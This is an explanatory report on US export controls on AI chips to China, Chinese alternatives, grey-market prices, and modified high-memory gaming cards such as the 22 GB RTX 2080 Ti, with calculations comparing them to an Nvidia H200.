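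The card's TPP is above 1,600, but at that level the rule controls only chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the card's density is lower. The density threshold drops at a TPP of 2,400, and the card would meet it there, but even the Founders Edition would have to be almost a third faster to reach that TPP.

The density is low because the card is old. Its TU102 chip is very large, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it with an older process that fits fewer transistors into each square millimetre. The RTX 4090's GPU is about a fifth smaller and scores three times as high.

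| Chip | TPP | Performance density | US position on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 1,720 | 2.3 | No licence needed |
| H20 (accelerator) | 2,370 | 2.9 | Licence needed since April 2025 under a separate order |
| RTX 5080 | 3,600 | 9.5 | No licence needed, because it is a gaming card |
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | 8.7 | Controlled, with a possible exception after notification |
| H200 (accelerator) | 15,800 | 19.4 | Licence needed, decided case by case |

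These scores come from Nvidia's published speeds and the chips' areas. The RTX 5080's density would put it under the stricter control if Nvidia sold it for data centres. Chinese shops can stock it legally because of the gaming exemption, and TechSpot's price lists from July included two models.

The RTX 2080 Ti doesn't depend on that exemption because its scores are too low for the controls to apply. Some workshops make its status as a gaming card less clear by fitting blower coolers meant for AI servers, which an official might consider marketing for data centres. Even then, the card would be outside the controls.

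Removing the half-speed limit on the card's tensor cores doesn't change its classification either, because the formula already uses the card's full speed with 16-bit sums. Putting several cards in one computer doesn't create a controlled product, because BIS scores each chip separately and its matching controls on computers depend on whether they contain a controlled chip.

The thresholds appear to be current. BIS revised the chip rules again in November 2026, but neither its summary nor the list of changes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Morrison Foerster, includes new thresholds. Other US restrictions still apply to sales to blacklisted companies and military users, so the card can be exported freely only to other customers.

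### Does the extra memory or the Hong Kong address matter?

Doubling the card's memory doesn't change its status, because neither TPP nor performance density depends on how much VRAM a card has.

The replacement memory chips aren't controlled as AI memory either. BIS has a separate control on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind in AI accelerators. It covers memory that transfers more than 2 GB per second for each square millimetre of its package. A GDDR6 chip on the RTX 2080 Ti transfers 56 GB per second and measures 12 by 14 mm:

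56 ÷ 168 ≈ 0.33 GB/s per mm²

That is a sixth of the limit, for the 1 GB and 2 GB chips alike.

Hong Kong counts as part of China under US export controls, as Morrison Foerster notes. The US government treated it separately and more favourably until 2020. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) also includes Hong Kong in China when describing the chip rules, but lists Macau separately. A company in Hong Kong therefore needs the same licence for an H200 as one in Shanghai.

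The US export controls have little bearing on the $499 sale. The shop doesn't need a US licence to bring old RTX 2080 Ti cards into Hong Kong. The controls are meant to keep advanced chips from reaching China, while this sale sends an old gaming card out of Hong Kong to a buyer in Europe or the United States.

### The H20 and the H200

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator to stay under the thresholds. Its TPP is about 30 points below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2, so it falls outside the table, like the RTX 2080 Ti. But its 96 GB of memory, with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second, made it much more useful for inference than you would expect from its TPP.

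In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. The order covered chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, neither of which the TPP formula counts. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use as planned. Officials reversed course in July and said they would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

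The H20 order is the closest the US controls have come to a rule about memory, but it concerned memory bandwidth rather than capacity. The modified RTX 2080 Ti has a bandwidth of 616 GB per second, less than a sixth of the H20's.

President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20.

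BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expected to refuse them. It now judges each application individually if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The MI325X is just under both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds them, with a TPP of about 36,000, so it still faces the presumption of denial.

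An exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for their chips because of the sale.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that a banned organization can't use the chips remotely.

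The chips must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. This also lets the US government collect its 25% as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese companies had received licences by then, but deliveries were still negligible.

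US paperwork may have caused some of the delay. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter say Kessler had pressured his staff to approve sales faster. But a US licence only permits a chip's export, and China also had to allow its import.

### China's limits on buying Nvidia chips

Chinese officials had been discouraging purchases since the summer of 2025. On 31 July, shortly after the US government said it would allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to track it or shut it down. Nvidia said the chip had no backdoor.

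Officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product designed for China. That autumn, customs officers increased their checks on Nvidia chips at major ports. The officials' guidance could be as effective as a ban because the companies need the same officials' permission for much of their business.

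China eased its block on the H200 in August 2026 by letting ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent import the first chips under licences decided case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips. Most of these chips had to stay outside the mainland.

In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The US government counted an H200 in Hong Kong as an export to China, but the Chinese government didn't consider it to have entered the mainland.

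The most likely reason for these limits is that China wants customers for its own chip makers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the Chinese government would rather build demand for domestic chips than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. James argues that the August deliveries came too late for Nvidia because Chinese-made chips had already taken over the market. The security concerns may also be sincere, especially since some US politicians had called for tracking features in exported chips.

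None of these reports describes a limit on old gaming cards. Other modified cards are sold openly in mainland China, and an RTX 2080 Ti would be an odd target for officials trying to win data-centre orders for Chinese companies.

### What Chinese buyers could get in December 2026

Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that its sales forecast included no Hopper sales to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter.

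Those sales were substantial, so deliveries must have picked up after Kessler spoke to Congress. But if each chip cost around $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000, fewer than ByteDance or Tencent alone could have bought under its US allowance. This fits Technopolis News's account that China was still refusing most deliveries when Nvidia stopped.

It isn't clear which government influenced the decision more. Technopolis News interprets it as Nvidia giving up a fight with Washington, because the company announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. China's refusals must also have made future sales hard to predict. Nvidia could still apply for licences under BIS's January policy if it reversed the decision.

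Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to another law firm's guide, Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore use a banned chip in Malaysia or Singapore without anyone shipping it to China.

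The licence requirement also covers chips for a company outside China if its parent company has its headquarters there, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May. So even then, a Chinese company couldn't buy restricted chips for its own data centre in another country without a licence, though it could be a customer of a data centre that someone else owned.

From 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Smaller rentals can continue, and the rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

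Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to keep serving these customers. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The controls restrict individual developers in China much less. New gaming cards below the 4,800 limit are legal to export, as are older cards like the RTX 2080 Ti. But the controls make it hard to get an RTX 4090 or the newer 32 GB RTX 5090, which scores about 6,700, and they leave few legal choices for someone who wants a single new Nvidia card with a lot of memory.

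### Arguments for and against the controls

The US government's main argument is about military power. BIS wrote in November that advanced computing could help train AI models to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. BIS (2026) presents the remote-access rule as a way to stop people from evading controls on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, adds a commercial and political aim, to protect "America's lead in the AI race", in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

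Nvidia has argued for years that the controls hurt the United States. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". He was concerned that Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia chips will write their software for Chinese ones, and that their money will help Nvidia's competitors improve. Kessler accepted part of this argument when he defended the H200 policy, saying in a BIS statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

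Feldgoise's account of China's motives suggests a reply. If the Chinese government is determined to build its own chip industry, selling China better Nvidia chips won't change that, and they will help Chinese AI companies in the meantime. The H200 episode partly supports him, since the US government offered a much stronger chip than the H20 and China refused most of the deliveries.

But it doesn't prove that Huang was wrong about the earlier controls. By 2026 Chinese companies had been through three years of changing US rules and seen the US government block a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with them. They had good reason to want a supplier that Washington couldn't cut off. Chinese officials might have pushed for domestic chips anyway, but they would probably have found it harder to persuade companies that could count on Nvidia's best products.

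Other critics think the controls have been too loose. Technopolis News writes that the H200 arrangement angered people who wanted to deny Chinese AI companies computing power. The cap on shipments and the buyer checks address only some of their concerns, because laboratory testing doesn't make an H200 any less useful for training a model. The site also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. If so, the physical controls were doing little to keep Chinese companies from using those chips, although renting them may have been legal at the time.

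The Chinese government objects to the whole approach. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries. The ministry threatened countermeasures but didn't name any. The complaint about other countries is partly justified for the November rule, which can require a Malaysian company to get American permission before it serves a Chinese customer in Malaysia. BIS responds that the computing power comes from American technology, and that banning chip shipments achieves little if the same customer can use the chips over the internet.

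The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the new rule could also reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to Technopolis News. Kress replied that Nvidia has enough unfilled orders for newer chips to protect its total revenue. Losing Chinese customers costs Nvidia little while others are waiting for every chip it can make, but it would lose much more if demand elsewhere fell.

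## What do AI developers in China use in place of restricted chips?

Large AI companies in China use Chinese accelerators and rent Nvidia chips abroad, though a US rule made renting harder in November 2026. Universities and small firms buy small quantities of Nvidia hardware, including gaming cards with extra memory. The 22 GB RTX 2080 Ti is one of the cheaper options, and cost about 2,200 yuan ($305) in China in 2025. The clearest evidence of Chinese demand for it comes from hobbyists on a forum.

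### Huawei's Ascend chips and their rivals

Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025 and had 41% of China's AI server market, while Nvidia had 55%, down from the 95% it claimed for 2022. If those shares are measured in chips, Chinese buyers took about 4 million in total.

The biggest Chinese supplier is Huawei, best known for phones and telecoms equipment. Its AI chips are called Ascend. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* says the company expected $12 billion in revenue from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, because of orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. The forecast depends on a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which went into mass production in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*.

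The research firm Bernstein projected that Huawei would have about half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8%, according to Park's *The Great Decoupling*. The companies' own figures roughly agree. If Huawei's $12 billion is half the market, the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter is about 10%. Neither figure includes chips that reached China without a licence.

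Huawei's Ascend chips are slower than Nvidia's. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the American think tank CFR. The H100 is the H200's predecessor and calculates at the same speed, but has less memory. Tom's Hardware puts Chinese data-centre chips five to ten years behind those of Nvidia and AMD. That estimate seems too long for speed, since the H100 only came out in 2022, but it may be fair for the factories that make the chips.

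Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, twice as many as the year before, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. At 60% of an H100's performance each, they would match 360,000 H100s. But Chinese AI companies need millions of chips, according to a Bloomberg article quoted by IEEE ComSoc, which also gives an estimate that Nvidia sold them a million H20s in 2024.

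Huawei can't easily get more chips made because US controls stop Chinese companies from having their best designs made in overseas factories. It depends mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. It also needs high-bandwidth memory, which *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified as the bottleneck. Park makes the same point about 2026. In theory, Huawei could make chips from 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside them, but it may not have enough memory for them.

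Software is another obstacle, because developers have written most AI programs for Nvidia's CUDA platform and moving a program to Ascend takes work. A company with hundreds of engineers can do that work once and use the result on thousands of chips, but a student with a downloaded model usually can't. This is one reason small users keep looking for Nvidia cards.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report cited in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

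### Licensed chips and rented computing

Licensed Nvidia chips were never a large part of the supply. The $2.4 billion in sales came to perhaps 80,000 H200s, a twentieth of the number of chips Chinese makers delivered in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, China allowed orders only for particular institutions and uses.

Renting chips was probably more important for the best-funded laboratories. Critics trace up to 20% of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China, according to Technopolis News. That figure would include both rented and smuggled chips, and its sources want tighter controls, so it is best treated as an upper limit. One rental company, Singapore's Megaspeed, sold Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

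Restricted chips used to be cheap to rent in China. In 2024, a server with eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips cost about $6 an hour there and $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. So there was no general shortage of restricted chips to rent then, at least of the older ones.

Rental prices have since risen almost everywhere. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as AI companies around the world competed for capacity. 方 reports that the price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, rose almost 10% in China in November, in the weeks after the US rule on remote access. In the United States, the price fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in November.

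The rule's threshold is about 760 H200s, so a university group or start-up that rents a few chips from a small provider may not notice any difference.

### Prices and volumes of unlicensed imports

A B300 server holds eight B300 chips and 2.1 TB of memory. In late 2025, one cost about 4 million yuan in China. The price rose to about 7 million yuan ($1 million) by the spring of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, and to over 8 million yuan by June, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026). In late November, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). A week later, 方 gave a price of $3 million.

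The same server cost about $400,000 in the United States in June. Ferreira says the Chinese price is five to six times the American one, which implies that the American price had also risen, to around $600,000.

Reuters' sources attributed the spring rise to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling. The November rule probably explains much of the later jump, because companies that could no longer count on renting chips abroad had a reason to want their own. But $3 million may be closer to what sellers ask than to what buyers pay. The same money would rent eight B300s at the American rate for about six years, and resellers in Shenzhen told reporters that they had none left and were steering buyers to older chips.

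*US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports almost the opposite, that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule. Both accounts could be true if many of those chips were in other countries, where data centres had lost Chinese customers. Sellers may also have been advertising servers they didn't yet have.

Volumes are harder to establish than prices. In 2025 the Financial Times examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At roughly $550,000 for an eight-chip server, that is about 15,000 chips. The hardware site Gamers Nexus, which investigated the trade in person, gives a consistent estimate of billions of dollars a year. Even 60,000 chips a year would be far fewer than the 1.65 million from Chinese makers, though each Nvidia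 chip can do several times as much work.

US prosecutors have brought cases against some of the people involved. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) reports that US authorities arrested two Chinese nationals in California in August 2025 over the alleged smuggling of GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars. The Justice Department is also criminally investigating Megaspeed, which officials suspect of diverting advanced chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

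The risk of US sanctions affects who buys Nvidia hardware. Reuters' sources said many Chinese technology companies avoid having it directly on their books. Sanctions would do less harm to a small company with no business in the United States.

### What universities and small firms buy

Some university laboratories had H200s before China let the first licensed ones in. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertised that his laboratory owned eight, according to a news analysis republished by LexisNexis. Researchers from several other institutions, including Tsinghua University, used four to train a model that detects AI-generated images. Four or eight chips are far fewer than a large AI company has, but enough for many research projects.

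Start-ups that run language models often choose the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell workstation card with 96 GB of memory, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. Exporting the card to China requires a licence, and its price there had risen from about 50,000 yuan to 130,000 yuan (roughly $20,000) by June 2026.

Prices also rose for older equipment. Servers with the A100, an accelerator from 2020, went from 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000 yuan (about $89,000) in about half a year, Tom's Hardware reports. Traders told the Financial Times that customers were also buying more gaming cards that workshops can modify for AI. The traders don't specify models in the published extracts, so their remark is evidence of demand for modified cards in general, but only weak evidence of demand for the RTX 2080 Ti.

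In academic work, a modified card can be a reasonable substitute for a restricted chip. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) collected the hardware listed in papers from leading conferences on language technology. The median paper's largest GPU had about 16 GB of memory in 2020 and 2021, so a 22 GB card would have been above the median then. By 2025 the median was nearly 48 GB, and the figure for the top tenth of papers had risen from at least 32 GB to at least 80 GB. These figures cover researchers everywhere and leave out papers that didn't mention their hardware, but they suggest that a 48 GB gaming card would give a Chinese laboratory about as much memory per GPU as its typical competitor.

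### How the workshops moved to newer cards

The RTX 4090 made the trade much bigger. Before the US restricted the card in late 2023, Chinese customers stockpiled it and Nvidia hurried to ship as many as it could, according to UNIKO's Hardware (2023). Factories then took the cards apart, moved each GPU and its memory to a new circuit board, and added a two-slot blower cooler so that the rebuilt card would fit in a server. The site gives an estimate that at least several thousand went to AI companies that couldn't get accelerators.

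The factories kept those cards' original memory but changed their shape, because an ordinary RTX 4090 is more than three slots thick and hard to fit in a server. Workshops also turned old RTX 3080s into 20 GB cards for AI, and a leaker found many of them in warehouses through the second-hand app Xianyu (also called Goofish), according to Tom's Hardware's *Old RTX 3080 GPUs repurposed and modded for Chinese market*.

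OC3D's *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D and 32GB RTX 4080* describes Chinese cloud companies that put cards with doubled memory into servers and rented them out, so developers could use the cards without owning them. Demand grew again after DeepSeek released its open-weight models, judging by the headline of The Information's *DeepSeek Spurs Black Market Demand for Nvidia Gaming Chips in China*.

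In 2025 the factories did the same to the RTX 5090. Wccftech reported that they converted the cards in bulk into server versions with blower fans, tested them and packed them for shipping to companies. The site said the full RTX 5090 was popular because it still had the AI performance that Nvidia had cut from the 5090 D, the version for China.

### The RTX 4090 with 48 GB

The 48 GB RTX 4090 is the best-documented of the newer modified cards. According to UNIKO's Hardware (2025), videos about it appeared on the Chinese site Bilibili from January 2025. By March, a shop on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, was asking 25,999 yuan for a liquid-cooled version, 2,000 yuan more than for the basic one. UNIKO's Hardware concluded from the full unboxing videos that factories were already shipping large numbers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* gives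 a similar price in dollars.

Modifying an RTX 4090 takes more work than modifying an RTX 2080 Ti. The RTX 4090 already has twelve 2 GB chips on one side of its board, so a workshop can't double the memory by putting in larger ones. It needs a board with places for twelve more chips on the back. Nvidia makes one for its professional RTX 6000 Ada, which has the same type of GPU and 48 GB of memory, but that card runs at 300 watts and the modified RTX 4090 at 450. UNIKO's Hardware identified two main board designs from teardown videos. Both resemble the boards of earlier RTX 4090 blower cards and have stronger power circuits than the RTX 6000 Ada would need.

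VIK-on, the Russian modder who first modified an RTX 2080 Ti to use 22 GB of memory, has explained how factories upgrade the RTX 4090 to 48 GB. HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* describes how he built a working card himself by moving a GPU and memory chips to a Chinese board that already had firmware for 48 GB. Tom's Hardware reports that the upgrade kit cost $142, without the GPU or memory.

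Another Russian-language YouTube channel tested a finished card with the graphics benchmark 3DMark, the 3D program Blender and the game Black Myth: Wukong. The card ran all three, but its blower reached 65 decibels, according to Deltia's Gaming's *RTX 4090 48GB VRAM Modded GPU In China Tested; Check Results*. That is as loud as a conversation and too loud for most bedrooms or offices. The tests show that the 48 GB card is real, but not how long one lasts in a server that runs day and night.

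The extra memory lets one of these cards hold a 70-billion-parameter language model at 4.5 bits, which would need two modified RTX 2080 Tis. Eight of the cards would have cost about 190,000 yuan in 2025 and provided 384 GB in total, which helps explain why small companies considered them when the price of an old A100 server reached 600,000 yuan.

### The RTX 5090 with 96 GB

In September 2026, Shenzhen Suqiao Intelligent Technology was advertising an RTX 5090 with 96 GB of memory on Alibaba for $3,888. An ordinary RTX 5090 has 32 GB. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* describes the card as technically plausible, and more plausible than a 128 GB version rumoured earlier. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has the same type of GPU and reaches 96 GB with 3 GB memory chips on both sides of the board.

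The price of $3,888 is harder to believe. It was 35% lower than the US price of an ordinary RTX 5090, which was about $6,000. The seller would have to get the GPU, a new board and three times the memory for much less than other people pay for the unmodified card, during a memory shortage. The official 96 GB card was selling in China for about five times the price of the modified one. If a workshop could supply an equivalent for so little, resellers would have bought them all and raised the price.

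The figure may have been meant to attract enquiries, or it may not have included the GPU. Until someone independent tests one, the advertisement isn't good evidence that the card exists.

| Card | Original and modified memory | Price in China | Price per GB | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 GB, 22 GB | 2,200 yuan (May 2025) | 100 yuan | Magazine test |
| RTX 3080 | 10 GB, 20 GB | 3,200 to 3,900 yuan (May 2025) | 160 to 195 yuan | Owners' accounts |
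| RTX 4080 | 16 GB, 32 GB | Over 10,000 yuan (August 2026) | Over 310 yuan | Sellers' listings |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB, 48 GB | 24,000 to 26,000 yuan (March 2025) | 500 to 540 yuan | Independent tests |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB, 96 GB | $3,888, or 26,300 yuan (September 2026) | 274 yuan | Advertisement |

The prices come from different stages of the memory shortage, so a buyer in late 2026 would probably pay more for the cards with 2025 prices. Newer and faster cards cost more per gigabyte, as you'd expect, except for the RTX 5090. That exception is another reason for doubt.

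TechSpot covered another card in December 2025, an RTX 5080 with 32 GB of memory. According to the site, modders are probably using custom tools and information stolen from Nvidia in a 2022 hack to get new cards to recognize memory that Nvidia never planned for.

Fakes make listings even less reliable. In January 2026 a Chinese repairer known as Brother Zhang exposed fake custom-built RTX 4080s on Xianyu, according to KOCPC's *Failed Challenge to Spot the Flaw!* (2026).

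### What Gamers Nexus saw

The Gamers Nexus team spent about three weeks in 2025 in Hong Kong, Shenzhen, other Chinese cities and Taiwan, and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews with traders, repairers and users. They visited the workshops themselves, while most reports on modified cards rely on photographs and sellers' descriptions.

The video team found independent repair shops that take usable GPUs and memory from dead boards and build cards with more VRAM than Nvidia's official versions. One person they met treated removing a GPU from its board and giving it new solder balls as routine. In a forum discussion AngleOff66 started about the video, another user points out that the team watched a shop build a 48 GB RTX 4090, and that the shop had to get its own circuit board because Nvidia doesn't make such a card.

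These shops repair whatever customers bring in, including some hardware that the US restricts, and Gamers Nexus doesn't regard them as part of the black market. Selling or using that hardware isn't illegal in China. When the team asked about the restrictions, several people answered with the same Chinese saying about keeping one eye open and one closed.

In Hong Kong the team also met a professor with a pile of GPUs that the US now controls, who insisted that he had obtained them legally. This is quite possible, since buying RTX 4090s before the rule changed didn't require a licence. Finding restricted cards in a Chinese laboratory therefore doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them.

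The team found people by asking each one to introduce the next, which is a good way to follow a supply chain. Their visits show that skilled workshops in several places will do this work for customers. But this method is a poor way to measure an industry, so the number of workshops and the number of cards they produce are still guesses.

### Who in China uses the 22 GB RTX 2080 Ti?

In May 2025, a user of the Chinese hardware forum Chiphell who wanted to try AI at home started the thread *2080ti 22g 还是 3080 20g* (2025) to ask whether to buy an RTX 2080 Ti modified to have 22 GB of memory or an RTX 3080 modified to have 20 GB. The RTX 2080 Ti cost about 2,200 yuan and the RTX 3080 about 3,900, though others had seen the RTX 3080 for less.

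Several people recommended buying two of the older cards because of the price and because they are simpler to modify than an RTX 3080, whose GPU a workshop has to move to a different board. One owner wrote that most people who seriously run AI choose the 22 GB card. He had been training models on his for two years without trouble, so he must have had it since about mid-2023, before the US restricted the RTX 4090.

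The extra 2 GB can also matter. A user with a 20 GB RTX 3080 got only 5 or 6 tokens per second from a 32-billion-parameter model, and others concluded that part of the model had spilled into the computer's ordinary memory. Someone else said a model that size needs 22 GB.

The newer RTX 3080 was faster for images. A user who had owned both cards reported that a 512 by 512 pixel picture took 1.6 seconds on the RTX 3080 and 2.2 seconds on the RTX 2080 Ti.

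Some users disliked the card. One had just had a 22 GB card fail and was still arguing with the seller. He warned that nearly all of them came from cryptocurrency mining and advised buying one with a warranty. Another replied that the seller might disappear before the warranty ran out. A third thought that anyone without four RTX 3090s or four 48 GB RTX 4090s should pay to use a model online instead. He also complained that the card couldn't use popular formats for compressed models, including AWQ. weicj's special version of vLLM now partly solves that problem by running a Qwen model in AWQ format on two of these cards, according to a post collected by Backlist. The post describes the pair as a $500 setup, or about $250 per card, but doesn't give the developer's location.

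The thread shows that the card was a familiar choice among hobbyists in China and that sellers offered it with a warranty, so the trade had been going for some time. With only 30 replies, the thread is too small to show how many people there use the card, and Xianyu and Taobao have not published sales figures. No report on the trade names a Chinese company, university or laboratory that uses the 22 GB RTX 2080 Ti. Cloud companies and AI start-ups appear in the reports on the RTX 4090 and newer cards.

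A buyer in Shenzhen who could get the card for about $305 in 2025 had no reason to pay a Hong Kong shop $499 for it on eBay a year later, unless the price in China had risen by more than half. That is possible because memory is so expensive.

### How many RTX 2080 Tis equal one H200?

Nineteen modified cards match the H200's calculating speed, and fewer are enough to match its memory:

| | One H200 | One modified RTX 2080 Ti | Cards needed to match |
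|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed with 32-bit sums | 989 TFLOPS | 53.8 TFLOPS | 19 |
| Memory | 141 GB | 22 GB | 7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | 616 GB/s | 8 |
| Power | 700 W | 250 W | 3 |

Removing the half-speed limit on the old card's tensor cores would cut the number of cards needed from 19 to 10, at least on paper. In the last row, a lower number is worse for the old card, because three RTX 2080 Tis use more power than an H200. Nineteen use 4,750 watts, nearly seven times as much as an H200.

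The price still looks attractive. Nineteen cards at $499 each cost $9,481, less than a third of the price of an H200, and have 418 GB of memory in total. Based on these totals, a laboratory that couldn't get an H200 might think old gaming cards would be an adequate substitute.

For training, it wouldn't. Training all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, which fits on one H200. No single RTX 2080 Ti can hold that much, so each of the 19 cards has to store a share. Before calculating a layer, each card has to collect the parts of it that the others hold. This happens once as the examples go forward through the model and again as the program works backward to calculate how each parameter should change. The cards then exchange and add up those changes.

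The weights take 16 GB at 16 bits, and so do the changes. In each training step, about 45 GB therefore has to pass through every computer's network connection. Nineteen cards need at least five computers with four slots each, and a 10-gigabit network, a reasonable choice for a small laboratory, carries 1.25 GB per second:

45 GB ÷ 1.25 GB/s = 36 seconds

If each card processes 4,096 tokens per step, the calculations take under 4 seconds at the cards' peak speed. An H200 would need about 4 seconds for the same number of tokens, but it holds the whole model in its own memory and doesn't wait for a network. The 19 cards would take roughly ten times as long, most of it spent waiting while still using electricity.

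A laboratory could reduce the wait by processing more tokens before each exchange, though very large batches eventually make training less efficient. It could also buy a 100-gigabit network, which would cut the 36 seconds to less than 4, but the equipment would use up some of the savings on the cards. NVLink wouldn't help much, since it joins only two of these cards. H200s in the same server can exchange data at up to 900 GB per second each, counting both directions, so they spend far less time waiting.

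Running a trained model puts much less load on the network than training one, if the cards split the model by layers. When someone asked about newer gaming cards without NVLink, one of the Chiphell users said the missing link matters a lot for training and little for inference. Nineteen old cards could run a 700-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits per parameter, although a single user would get no more speed than one card's memory bandwidth allows.
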